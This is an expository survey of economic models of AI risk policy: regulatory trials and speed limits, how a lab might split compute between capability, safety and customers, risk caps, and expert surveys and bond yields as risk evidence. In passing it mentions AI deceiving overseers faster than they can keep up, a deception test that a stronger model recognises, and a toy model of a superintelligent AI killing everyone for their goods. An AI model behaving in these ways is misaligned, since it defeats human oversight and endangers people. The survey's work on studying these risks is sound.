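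The 2026 result also defines the best outcome by the regulator's beliefs, so the same policy keeps good products off the market if the regulator is too pessimistic. The policy works only if the regulator can withdraw the product after the trial, which would be impossible if the developer had published an AI model for anyone to download. When release is irreversible, the regulator in the economic model either allows or forbids it based on the evidence available at the start.

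Some developers already limit releases voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. In their model, a developer runs such a trial when it would itself suffer enough from the harm, but it makes the trial larger than society would want.

Investigating harm takes resources that a firm could spend on innovation. In *Regulation and Responsible Innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2025) find that the regulator should sometimes do all of this work, even though firms can start it before a product reaches the market.

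### A speed limit that allows for private knowledge

A developer may also learn things that the regulator never sees. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) include both learning by using and learning by waiting, and let the firm learn privately in both ways. They look for the rule with the best worst-case result, where the cases differ in what the firm learns and in how much more it gains, or less it loses, than society does.

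The answer is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm can scale up the technology by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology, and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. Below the cap, the firm pays no tax and chooses its own pace.

The rule works because the firm is more eager to continue than society is. Suppose success is worth $100 million to both, while failure costs society $300 million and the firm only $100 million. Society would want to stop if the chance of failure were above 25 percent, but the firm would stop only above 50 percent. So whenever the firm's private evidence makes it stop, society would want it to stop too. If the firm continues when it should not, the cap limits how far it goes. In the worst case, the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, and society does as well as it would if the regulator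 were in direct control.

Under a constant tax on each unit of development, the expected loss can be arbitrarily large because the tax sets no upper limit on development. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) describe a firm that becomes slightly more optimistic after each step without a disaster. Its optimism is always just strong enough to justify another step, although society would have stopped given the same evidence.

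For a technology with a finite number of levels, the 2026 paper also shows that, among the rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. This matters because a firm that expects the rules to change may speed up or slow down to influence them.

The guarantee covers uncertainty about the firm but not mistakes by the regulator, which still needs a sound estimate of the risk and of how its own evidence will improve. In the two-period example, the first-period cap would be zero if the regulator learned about harm only from the passage of time, and 81 percent if it learned only from use. Koh and Sanguanmoo's theorem would support a speed limit in both cases, but it can't be used to determine which cap is right. Their model also has a single firm, so it leaves out the pressure to keep up with rivals.

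Koh and Sanguanmoo note that a speed limit can also give safety research time to make a dangerous technology safe. The regulator would then need to estimate both how quickly people learn about the danger and how quickly safety research works. A developer choosing how much computing power to give to safety also needs the second estimate.

### What a regulator would have to observe

The policies differ mainly in the information they require.

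| Policy | What the regulator has to know |
|---|---|
| Delay adoption sector by sector | The damage each sector could suffer, the chance that it could not switch back, and how quickly time reveals harm |
| Encourage use in order to learn | How much each additional user reveals, and whether people could stop using the technology |
| Make developers liable | How much damage occurred, who caused it, whether they can pay, and whether they judge the risk as the regulator does |
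| Limit a trial, then approve or withdraw | The number of users, the results of the trial, and the likely harm to participants |
| Set an adaptive speed limit | How far the technology has advanced, and the regulator's own best estimate of the risk |

Trials and speed limits look more practical than taxes on harm because they don't require the regulator to know what developers privately believe. A company can count the users of a released product and an auditor can check the count, but progress inside a laboratory is harder to measure. A limit on users does not restrict what a company does with an unreleased model, and a limit on computing power becomes looser as algorithms improve. A speed limit on development would therefore need regular tests of internal models by people with enough access to notice if a developer was hiding the models' capabilities.

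Governments would need such people before they knew where to set the limit. *Radical Optionality*, a policy essay, recommends building this capacity now, because rules made too early may be badly designed and rules made too late may have no effect. The models support that advice in one respect, because waiting has option value only if someone is learning in the meantime and can act on the results.

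## How a developer should divide its computing power

Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* and its companion *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* model a single laboratory that splits its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, within limits set by a regulator. A safety budget set as a share of GDP does not determine how a developer should use the chips it already has. Most of the judgments about risk in both papers come from an August 2026 policy proposal.

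### Four ways to pace development

Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The following week, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offered four options for a domestic rule.

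The simplest option is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. Another option would set minimum shares, such as 70 percent of compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that companies must publish. A third would let companies use AI models in their research only if the models finished training at least nine months earlier. The last would cap the existential risk that each company may create, for example at 1 percent a month, as judged by outside assessors with the same access as employees.

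The AI Futures Project considers the risk cap the best option in principle, because it rewards anything that lowers risk, including safer but less efficient algorithms. The cap is also the hardest option to run well, since companies would pressure the assessors for favourable judgments.

The proposal illustrates the cap with numbers chosen "for the sake of example", including an 18-month takeoff period and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, both of which Gan's race model also uses. The period starts with the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering. In this example, the cap lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China, which would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. With three companies, the average risk would be roughly 1 percent per company per month.

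That monthly figure fits only if the takeoff period stays close to 18 months. If three companies each average a 1 percent risk a month, their monthly risks over 18 months sum to 0.54, which gives a 42 percent chance of catastrophe. If caution lengthened the period to 30 months, the same monthly average would give a 59 percent chance.

### Equations for capability, knowledge and hazard

In Gan's model, capability, F, rises from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at the end of the takeoff period. Its speed is

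dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK),

where K is the laboratory's total compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share that goes to capability research. The function φ(F) is the research productivity of the current model, which rises tenfold over the period because better models do research faster. The square root represents diminishing returns, so halving research compute slows progress to 71 percent of its previous speed.

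Suppose a laboratory halves its research share from 50 to 25 percent. The square root of compute doubles every 12 months, so the research completed by month t is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1. With a 50 percent share, the laboratory finishes in month 18, when this expression equals 1.83. With a 25 percent share, it completes only 71 percent as much research each month, so the expression has to reach 1.83 × 1.41, or 2.59. That takes 22.1 months, a delay of about 4.1 months. Without growth in compute, the delay would be 7.5 months. The function φ(F) does not affect the comparison, because the laboratory's models are equally productive at each level of capability in both cases.

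Safety knowledge, S, grows at the rate

dS/dt = σ × [½ + ½√(s/0.05)],

where s is safety's share of compute and σ is safety productivity, 0.086 a month. At the usual 5 percent share, half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because the laboratory also learns by studying the models it has deployed. The other half has diminishing returns. Doubling the share to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only 21 percent, and putting every chip into safety makes learning 2.74 times as fast.

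The hazard rate is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

Here h(F) is the state risk of operating a model with capability F, and k(F) is the transition risk of each step forward. Adding 0.69 to S halves both. Half of the danger at full speed is state risk, and three quarters of it arises in the upper half of the capability range, which the laboratory crosses in the last three months. By then the hazard rate has reached 1.2 a month, which would mean a 70 percent chance of catastrophe if it lasted a full month.

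### Who should give up compute for safety

The regulator in Gan's model minimises the chance of catastrophe within two limits. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, and customers may lose only a set amount of service. The value of service rises with the square root of customers' compute multiplied by the quality of the model. In the main case, the limit on lost service is 11.5 percent of what customers would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth.

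If all the extra safety compute is taken from serving customers, this budget lowers the customer share from 45 to 35.2 percent and raises the safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent. Capability research keeps its 50 percent, so no capability is delayed. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent.

The regulator could take the compute from capability research instead. Starting from the new allocation, moving one more percentage point from capability research to safety delays the end of development by about three days. This removes 25 percent more hazard than moving a point from customers, because safety knowledge has longer to build up before the most dangerous models arrive. Customers still lose something, since they wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research frees when development ends.

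The better source of compute depends on how many of those chips customers can use after development ends. If they can use them all, their share of compute rises to 95 percent, so a delay deprives them of a lot of service. They then lose 68 percent more service when a percentage point of compute comes from capability research than when it comes directly from them, so customers should supply the compute. If customers can never use more than 45 percent, they lose 6 percent less service when the point comes from research, and taking it from there still removes more hazard. The compute should come from research if customers' eventual share is below 63.5 percent, and from customers if it is above.

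The threshold is very sensitive to the model's assumptions.

| Change to the model | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 63.5% |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of services | 106.5% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% |
| Research speed rises in proportion to compute | 41.1% |
| Extra service loses value faster (an exponent of ¼ instead of ½) | 239.9% |
| Extra service loses value more slowly (an exponent of ¾) | 42.9% |

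If the threshold is above 95 percent, compute for extra safety work should come from research, however much compute customers can use. At the main budget, the threshold passes 95 percent once research starts with more than 64 percent of compute. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73 percent of compute spending was not for paying customers, so Gan concludes that extra safety work should come out of capability research. The 2025 minimum was 62 percent, which supported the opposite conclusion. Both figures count free users and internal use as research, so the true research share could be below 64 percent in either period.

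Estimates of demand also support taking compute from research. The amount of text that customers buy from language models responds only moderately to its price, which implies that the value of additional service falls quickly as more is provided. These are short-run estimates, though, and customers may find more uses for AI over time.

At the main budget, whether the regulator can also cut research matters less than this sensitivity suggests. Allowing it to do so lowers the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.9 percentage points, compared with the best schedule that takes compute only from customers. If society is willing to give up six times as much service, cutting research as well lowers the chance by a further 9 to 16 points.

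### Why early safety work is worth more

Changing when the laboratory does safety work achieves more than changing who supplies the compute. In one of Gan's schedules, safety gets 25.8 percent of compute until capability reaches 0.3, then returns to 5 percent. Customers lose no more service than before, but the chance of catastrophe is 52 percent instead of 58. A twelve-stage schedule starts with more than a third of compute in safety, returns to 5 percent halfway through the capability range, and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51 percent.

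These schedules are less weighted toward the start than they seem, because capability rises slowly at first. It takes about 12 of the 18 months to reach 0.3 and about 15 to reach the halfway point.

Early safety research is worth more because its findings protect against all the danger still ahead. It also costs less, because a given share of the developer's compute contains fewer chips early on and the models running on them are less useful to customers.

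If development at full speed carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe rather than 75 percent, the twelve-stage schedule lowers that chance to 14 percent. Cumulative risk falls by about 49 percent in both cases, from 1.386 to 0.714 in the 75 percent case and from 0.288 to 0.148 in the 25 percent case. The best way to divide compute does not depend on the starting probability.

In growth models such as Aschenbrenner's, by contrast, societies spend more on safety as they get richer. The results differ partly because Gan assumes that learning depends on safety's share of compute, not on the number of chips. A 5 percent share therefore produces the same knowledge in month 18 as at the start, even though it contains eight times as many chips. If learning also rose with the square root of the number of chips, growth in compute would no longer favour early work, but the decline in the remaining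 danger still would. Later work could also be better if stronger models made safety research much more productive. In this model, productivity would have to grow at least 3.2-fold over the takeoff period for safety's share to rise relative to customers' share.

This affects when a government should act. The Institute for Progress proposes setting risk thresholds for automated AI research and moving resources to customers or safety work only when research crosses one. If research first crossed a threshold a year into the takeoff period, the laboratory would have missed most of the months when extra safety work requires the least sacrifice.

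### Choosing a rule before knowing how well safety research works

The regulator may have to choose the shares before it learns how well safety research works. Gan uses minimax regret, which selects the rule that, in its worst case, falls least short of the best rule in hindsight. Suppose rule A leaves a 50 percent chance of catastrophe if safety research works well and 90 percent if it works badly, while rule B leaves 56 and 88 percent. Rule A is at most 2 points worse than the better rule, while rule B can be 6 points worse. Minimax regret therefore selects rule A, and the regulator doesn't have to estimate how likely each case is.

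Gan applies the method to 13 versions of the safety technology and 11,804 rules for dividing compute. The versions differ in how productive safety research is, how well knowledge carries over to stronger models and whether danger continues after development ends. Each rule has to keep the same shares throughout and stay within the limits on lost service and delay in every version. When customers can use all the freed compute, the best rule gives 50 percent to capability research, 14.5 percent to safety and 35.5 percent to customers. In the ten versions where safety work doesn't advance capability, no other permitted rule does better.

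In those ten versions, the same rules fit the regulator's budget however well safety research works, and the regulator usually does best by choosing as much safety as that budget allows. If safety research is a quarter as productive as in the baseline, the chosen rule has no regret, meaning that no other rule within the budget would do better, but it still leaves a 97 percent chance of catastrophe.

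### When safety work also advances capability

Regret is larger when safety research also makes models more capable. In Gan's model of this spillover, a fifth of safety compute counts as capability research. The AI Futures Project assumes the same fraction when it estimates that devoting 25 percent of compute to safety would advance capability as much as devoting another 5 percent to capability research. Its proposal leaves only 5 percent for capability research, so the spillover would double the effective amount.

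Spillover barely changes the risk under Gan's chosen rule, raising the chance of catastrophe from 58.1 to 58.7 percent. But customers get better models sooner, which makes up for some of the service they lose. A regulator that knew about the spillover could therefore justify more safety work and lower the chance of catastrophe to about 53 percent.

Learning whether spillover exists would therefore eliminate the worst regret in this exercise, 5.9 points, while learning whether safety research is weak would not reduce it. This ranking depends on what the regulator can decide. Here, the regulator has already fixed how much service customers may lose and must let development finish. A regulator that could stop development would have good reason to find out first whether safety research works.

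The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability and doubts that a regulator could separate them. It would require companies to spend a share of their compute on safety research and publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute for capability research would then be funding work that also benefited its competitors. The required share might start at 5 percent and rise to 25 percent if the research seemed to improve safety without advancing capability too much. However, companies might keep their best algorithms out of the experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the safety research less relevant to their strongest models.

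### When a risk cap and a deadline conflict

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the regulator promises to keep the hazard rate below a ceiling and not to delay any level of capability by more than 12 months. The ceiling is 4.92 percent a month for all three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on safety productivity.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state risk of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research has to halve this risk about 5.84 times, since 2^5.84 is about 57. Even with all compute devoted to safety research, each halving takes 2.94 months, so the whole reduction takes 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 months of delay.

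If safety research is half as productive, the same reduction takes 34 months, and no plan can meet both the ceiling and the limit on delay. Meeting both requires productivity of at least 17.2/30, or 57 percent of the baseline. The true minimum is higher because this calculation leaves no compute for developing the model. A regulator that cannot rule out lower productivity has to raise the ceiling, allow more delay or find some other way to make the final model less dangerous.

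### Learning first and developing later

One plan comes close to this minimum. For the first 12 months, the laboratory puts all its compute into safety. By the end of that year it has four times as many chips, so 12.5 percent of its compute can do as much capability research as 50 percent could have done at the start. The laboratory then follows the original 18-month development path one year late and puts the other 87.5 percent into safety.

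Under this plan, the developer keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69 percent of the baseline. This threshold is higher than the 57 percent minimum mostly because transition risk doubles the hazard at the last step, so the hazard must be halved one more time. The plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe if productivity is 69 percent of the baseline, and a 2 percent chance if productivity is at the baseline.

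Customers lose 13 percent of the services they would have received over five years, and they receive nothing for the first 30 months. The five-year loss is only 13 percent because compute and model quality grow so quickly that most of the value arrives later. As in Gan's race model, compute keeps growing without any income from customers. Without that income, a real company might be unable to buy the chips that let it repeat its earlier research with such a small share of its compute.

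Customers lose less if the regulator can rule out productivity below the baseline. The laboratory then learns for 7.5 months before giving 21 percent of its compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. Customers lose 4.1 percent of services over five years, though they still lose about half over the first two. At baseline productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent.

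The benefit of waiting another month is

σ × A − w,

where A is the cumulative risk still ahead and w is the hazard rate of keeping the current model in use. At the start, with the usual safety share, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. A month of waiting therefore removes about 8 percent of the cumulative risk. The benefit shrinks as the current model becomes more dangerous and less risk remains ahead. After about month 16, waiting adds more risk than it removes. This calculation assumes that the laboratory later resumes at the same pace, without using the compute it gained while waiting to catch up.

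### Fixed shares or a risk cap

The AI Futures Project expects a well-run risk cap to work better than fixed shares of compute. It argues that fixed shares slow development mostly while models are still weak, whereas extra time is more useful later, when AI can help with safety research. In the baseline of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, however, fixed shares work better than a risk cap. The next table shows the chance of catastrophe under three rules, each adjusted to delay development by up to 12 months. Without any rule, the chance is 75 percent in every row.

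| Safety technology | Fixed shares | Early pause for safety research | Risk cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16% | 20% | 65% |
| Productivity is a quarter of the baseline | 60% | 54% | 99.5% |
| Productivity triples as models improve | 12% | 20% | 10% |
| Half of safety knowledge fails to carry over | 28% | 33% | 77% |
| A fifth of safety compute advances capability | 16% | 26% | 99% |

The risk cap does best only when stronger models make safety research more productive, and the AI Futures Project gives this effect as its reason for preferring the cap. The disagreement is therefore largely about how the productivity of safety research changes over time.

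The cap also does badly because the simulated laboratory develops at full speed until it reaches the ceiling, then slows just enough to stay there. When safety research is weak, it must stay at the ceiling for so long that total risk can exceed the risk at full speed. A cap on monthly risk therefore limits total risk only loosely. Thirty months exactly at the baseline ceiling would carry a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, while a laboratory that learns first also stays within that ceiling but faces only a 2 percent chance at baseline productivity.

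If safety research achieved nothing, fixed shares of compute would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, because the laboratory would spend longer with each dangerous model. A year's pause at the start would lower the chance by almost 5 points, because the laboratory would resume with more compute and pass through the dangerous capability levels faster. That benefit could disappear if moving faster made each step riskier.

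### What happens if danger continues

Both of Gan's papers include danger only during development. The hazard rate peaks just before the final AI model is complete, then drops to zero. One possible justification is that a highly capable AI still under human control could help align its successors. But that AI would remain in use, and people would still have to keep control of it.

The results of the plan that learns first depend heavily on this assumption. At 69 percent of baseline productivity, the final model's state risk is about 0.025 a month when development ends. If that risk then fell only as fast as safety knowledge grows with the usual 5 percent share, it would eventually add about 0.41 to cumulative risk, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 39 percent instead of 8 percent. At baseline productivity, the chance would be about 5 percent instead of 2 percent.

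The advice about who should give up compute changes less. The 63.5 percent threshold rises to at most 66.2 percent, however much danger continues after development ends, because the extra knowledge from either source also protects people then.

### What happens if safety knowledge becomes outdated

In the baseline, everything researchers learn from early models protects equally well against later ones, but in practice some of it probably would not. For example, a test that reliably detects deception in one model might fail on a stronger model that recognises the test.

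If half of the knowledge is lost over the takeoff period, the learn-first plan requires safety research to be 7 percent more productive than the baseline, so it exceeds the ceiling even if the baseline estimate is correct. If safety productivity also triples over the period, the best time for a year-long pause moves from the start to month 9, but waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30 percent to 27 percent. The original ceiling rules out both pauses, because a year of safety research would not make the final models safe enough.

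### Why safety productivity is so hard to pin down

Nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. In the baseline, Gan attributes the whole fall in that chance, from 75 to 40 percent, to safety research during a pause. But the AI Futures Project expects its risk cap to also reduce risk by giving companies reason to monitor their AI systems more closely, choose safer designs and stop using models that misbehave. The baseline therefore probably overstates safety productivity.

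A modest change in the forecast also matters. If the pause lowered the chance of catastrophe to 50 percent instead of 40, the estimated productivity would fall by 30 percent, about as large a shortfall as the plan that learns first can tolerate. The AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment, so an error of 10 percentage points would not be surprising.

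A useful measurement would show how much a piece of safety work lowers the risk that assessors assign to a model. Counting papers or completed tests would not be enough. Outside assessors could estimate a company's risk before and after a large safety project, although their estimates would still be judgments. The AI Futures Project cites a risk report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, as an example of outside assessment, but that report gives no numerical estimates of risk.

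## How modellers limit the influence of their own beliefs

Nobody has measured most of the quantities in these models, so a modeller who already fears AI, or already dismisses the fear, can usually choose inputs that give the answer they expect. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen complained on the podcast *EconTalk* that people who feared extinction from AI had never offered a model at all. The forum post *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes him as saying that after 20 years of discussion "there isn't a single model done". He contrasted this with Covid-19 and climate change, where anyone could look at the models, judge them and check them against data.

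Cowen's claim was too strong, because Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had published their race model ten years earlier and Aschenbrenner had drafted his model of growth and extinction in 2019. But nobody had tested either model against data on catastrophes, because no such data exist. One reader of the forum post had built a small simulation in which alignment improves until AI systems deceive people faster than people can oversee them. By this reader's account, Cowen agreed that it was cool but not actual evidence. Another reader thought that any mathematics at this stage would be a "pretense of knowledge", the economist Friedrich Hayek's phrase for false precision in his own field. Others suspected that such a model could be adjusted to produce any result its author wanted.

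An AI safety researcher who shared this last suspicion answered Cowen anyway, using a standard economic model in which people start with some goods and trade them at market prices. One trader is a superintelligent AI, which can kill everyone else before trading begins and take what they own. The AI always does at least as well by killing them. Suppose it owns goods worth 10 and everyone else together owns goods worth 90. Trade only lets the AI exchange its goods for others worth 10, whereas killing everyone else gives it goods worth 100.

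The researcher admits that adding this option feels almost like cheating. The result follows because the AI can kill everyone without losing anything, always wants more, and has no use for living people, since the model leaves out production. A commenter suggested adding it. If people kept producing goods and trade with them was worth 120 to the AI, it would do better to let them live than to seize the 90, unless it could build machines to replace them.

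The doubters were therefore right that a modeller can reach either conclusion by changing one assumption. But writing the model down helps, as Cowen said, because critics can now point to the assumption they think is wrong. One critic may reject the conclusion because they think AI will never be able to kill everyone, and another because they think developers will give it safe goals, so different evidence would change their minds.

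### The precedent in climate economics

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, had already criticized the climate models that Cowen held up as an example. In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), he argued that models combining the climate and the economy were "close to useless as tools for policy analysis". Economists use these models to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. The estimates ranged from about $10 to well over $200, largely because economists had chosen different discount rates.

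Pindyck also objected that the formulas that convert warming into lost output had no basis in theory or evidence. Martin Weitzman showed in 2012 how much the choice of formula can matter. At 2 degrees of warming, a standard formula and Weitzman's alternative both give a loss of about 1 percent of output. At 6 degrees, the standard formula gives 8 percent and Weitzman's gives 50 percent. Economists cannot use past damage to choose between them, because nobody has lived through 6 degrees of warming.

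Pindyck's last complaint was that the models could not help assess the possibility of a climate catastrophe, which he considered the main reason to act. He thought their equations gave an impression of knowledge and precision that the economists did not have. The criticism applies more strongly to models of AI risk, because climate economists have physics and a long temperature record for half of their model, while AI modellers have nothing comparable for the hazard rate.

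### Numbers, formulas, structure and omissions

A modeller's beliefs are easiest to see in the numbers they choose. Anyone who thinks the 1 percent risk in Jones's model is too low can replace it with 5 percent and solve the model again.

The shape of a formula is harder to question. In Jones's baseline, spending a year's GDP removes half of the removable risk, and his exponential curve implies that the first $100 billion removes about a quarter of 1 percent of it. If the fraction left were instead 1/(1 + √x), where x is spending in years of GDP, a year's GDP would still remove half, but the first $100 billion would remove 5.5 percent, more than 20 times as much. The first dollar would also be so effective that the best budget could never be zero. Both curves fit Jones's calibration equally well, so whether the best budget can be zero depends on which curve the modeller chooses.

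A formula can also link two beliefs so that changing one changes the other. Growiec and Prettner describe their results as "extremely sensitive" to risk aversion, but in their utility function the same number also sets how willing people are to give up consumption now for more of it later. Someone who strongly dislikes risk but does not mind waiting therefore cannot enter both attitudes.

A model's structure is the set of events it contains and how they connect. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated AI risk by multiplying the probabilities of six conditions that must all hold for a catastrophe to happen. If each has an 80 percent chance, the chance of catastrophe is 26 percent. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, replied that one could just as well assume catastrophe and list what has to go right to prevent it. If that list had six items, each with an 80 percent chance, the chance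 of catastrophe would be 74 percent.

An entry to an essay contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy changed how Carlsmith's model treats time. In the essay's version, an AI catastrophe, a solution to alignment and unrelated disasters can happen in any order, and whichever happens first decides the outcome. The essay took the dates from a 2022 survey of people who follow AI risk and simulated the sequence of events thousands of times. The chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell by about a third, from 9.8 to 6.7 percent.

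The probability of each step stayed fixed at the survey's average, so the change came from timing alone. The median respondent expected the catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and the solution in 2060, so in a model that uses only the medians, the solution always arrives a few years too late. But about a fifth of respondents expected the solution first, and random draws give their answers some weight.

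The new structure also reflects beliefs, including the optimistic assumption that alignment arrives in a single step and then removes the danger completely. Part of the drop in estimated risk came from other disasters, such as nuclear war, happening first. The essay is good evidence that a model's structure can matter as much as a dispute over numbers, but much weaker evidence that the true risk is a third lower.

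Omissions are the hardest to notice, because the model contains no line that a critic could dispute. RAND, an American policy research organisation, assumes that safety is solved in its growth scenario for AI agents. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models how investment in chips and research affects the tasks AI can do, and how this affects output and consumption. A planner chooses investment to maximise the present value of consumption, and none of the model's three modules includes a chance of catastrophe.

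*GATE* has an optional setting in which AI research benefits people other than the investor, so investors spend too little on it. The model has no matching option for harm to other people. A user can therefore find that investors build AI too slowly, but not that the danger to others makes them build it too fast. This omission is reasonable for studying how automation affects growth, but it biases any advice about how fast to build AI.

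### Asking experts how large the risk is

Pindyck surveyed experts about the chance of extreme outcomes after criticising the climate models, and AI modellers also rely on surveys. The figures of 5 and 10 percent that Jones cites come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Different groups of respondents answered different versions of a question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

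| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction, so the probability of extinction from loss of control should not exceed the probability of extinction from AI overall. The median answer for loss of control was nevertheless twice as high. Different people answered the two versions of the question, and many probably chose round numbers, which may explain part of the gap.

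A modeller also has to choose between the median and the mean. For the version with a time limit, the median is 5 percent and the mean is 14.4 percent. Spread evenly over a century, these come to about 0.5 percent and 1.5 percent a decade. Jones's baseline of 1 percent lies between them.

Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting. They cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the question was asked. The graduates gave much lower estimates after seeing the odds of other unlikely events. Only 15 percent of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part. Those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates. They may have learned something the others had not, or may have thought about the risk because it already worried them.

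Who is asked can change the answer even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who attended a discussion at Harvard. Before the event, their median answer to an adapted version of the first question was about 50 percent, ten times the researchers' figure. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

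Even a perfect survey might not measure the risk these models need. Jones's formula starts from the risk if nobody spends anything on safety, but most people probably take into account the research and laws they expect when they answer. Someone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous but expects governments to act and someone who thinks it is fairly safe might both answer 5 percent, though the first has far more reason to want a large safety budget. The Harvard survey's question included the word "unimpeded" in parentheses, which may have brought the answers closer to the risk without intervention, but may also have raised them.

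A later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), separates the risk from beliefs about how fast AI will improve. In May and June 2026, a panel of experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the world's people die within five years.

| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
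| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people | 1% | 5% | 10% |

This catastrophe is much less severe than extinction, so the figures cannot be used directly in Jones's formula, but they are relevant to whether rapid progress is dangerous. Optimists and pessimists on the panel both wrote that rapid progress raises the risk because society has less time to adapt. Their reasoning fits better with models in which protection takes time than with models in which faster growth means fewer years of exposure. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of speed, because a world with slow progress to 2030 may also have much weaker AI for decades afterwards.

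A report can misstate what survey answers mean. In *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about an earlier report on the same panel, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its description of one result. The average expert had predicted that 23 percent of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had followed the "rapid" scenario. The report had presented this as a 23 percent probability of rapid progress. Someone who was certain that progress would be slow, but expected 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid, could have given the same answer.

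Economists' estimates of extinction risk would be useful, but the September 2026 poll by the University of Chicago's Clark Center does not provide them. The column that introduces the poll, the Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), opens with the chance of an AI disaster and then turns to overvalued shares and circular financing. Steve Kaplan, one of the finance experts in the poll whose comments appear in Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* (2026), calls the balance of risk and return "extremely favorable", but he means the risk of investment losses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) covers 69 leading economists and is also about AI's effects on the economy.

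### What bond prices reveal

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so their beliefs might be more reliable than answers to a survey. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish suggest looking for those beliefs in long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. In a simple version of the theory, the real interest rate is

r = ρ + γg + δ,

where ρ is impatience, γ is risk aversion, g is expected growth in consumption and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. People who expect to be much richer later have little reason to save now, and neither do people who expect to be dead. Lenders then have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

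When γ = 2, raising expected growth by one percentage point raises the interest rate by two points, and so does a 2 percent yearly chance of extinction. A modeller who saw a high interest rate therefore could not tell whether investors expected rapid growth or extinction, but a low rate would suggest that they expected neither. Rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low when Chow and colleagues wrote, so they concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly underestimating it.

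*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines how American bond yields moved around 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks, although the theory implies that news of faster AI progress should raise them. The falls were concentrated around releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

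In the simplest model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. An extreme outcome is either extinction or such abundance that nobody needs savings. The second interpretation is hard to believe because, if the effect of every release had lasted, the 30 releases together would have cut the estimated yearly chance by almost three percentage points. Investors would have had to start with a very high estimate, then become less worried or less hopeful each time AI improved.

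Other models explain the falling yields without assuming that confidence in growth has fallen. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University. In Maresca's model, AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent a year, yet the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. In Andrews and Farboodi's account of the mechanism, AI shifts wealth toward people who own risky assets such as shares, while the people who set the price of safe bonds expect to consume less. They add that wealthy people may save more of their gains, and that AI may make government debt safer by improving public finances.

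The estimated effect also depends on which releases are included. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) finds that bond yields rose by roughly a tenth of a percentage point around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download. When these are combined with the other releases, the total effect is hard to distinguish from zero. Bond prices are therefore fairly good evidence that investors react to AI news, but a modeller must choose a theory of interest rates before using them to estimate the probability of extinction.

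### Borrowed numbers and break-even tests

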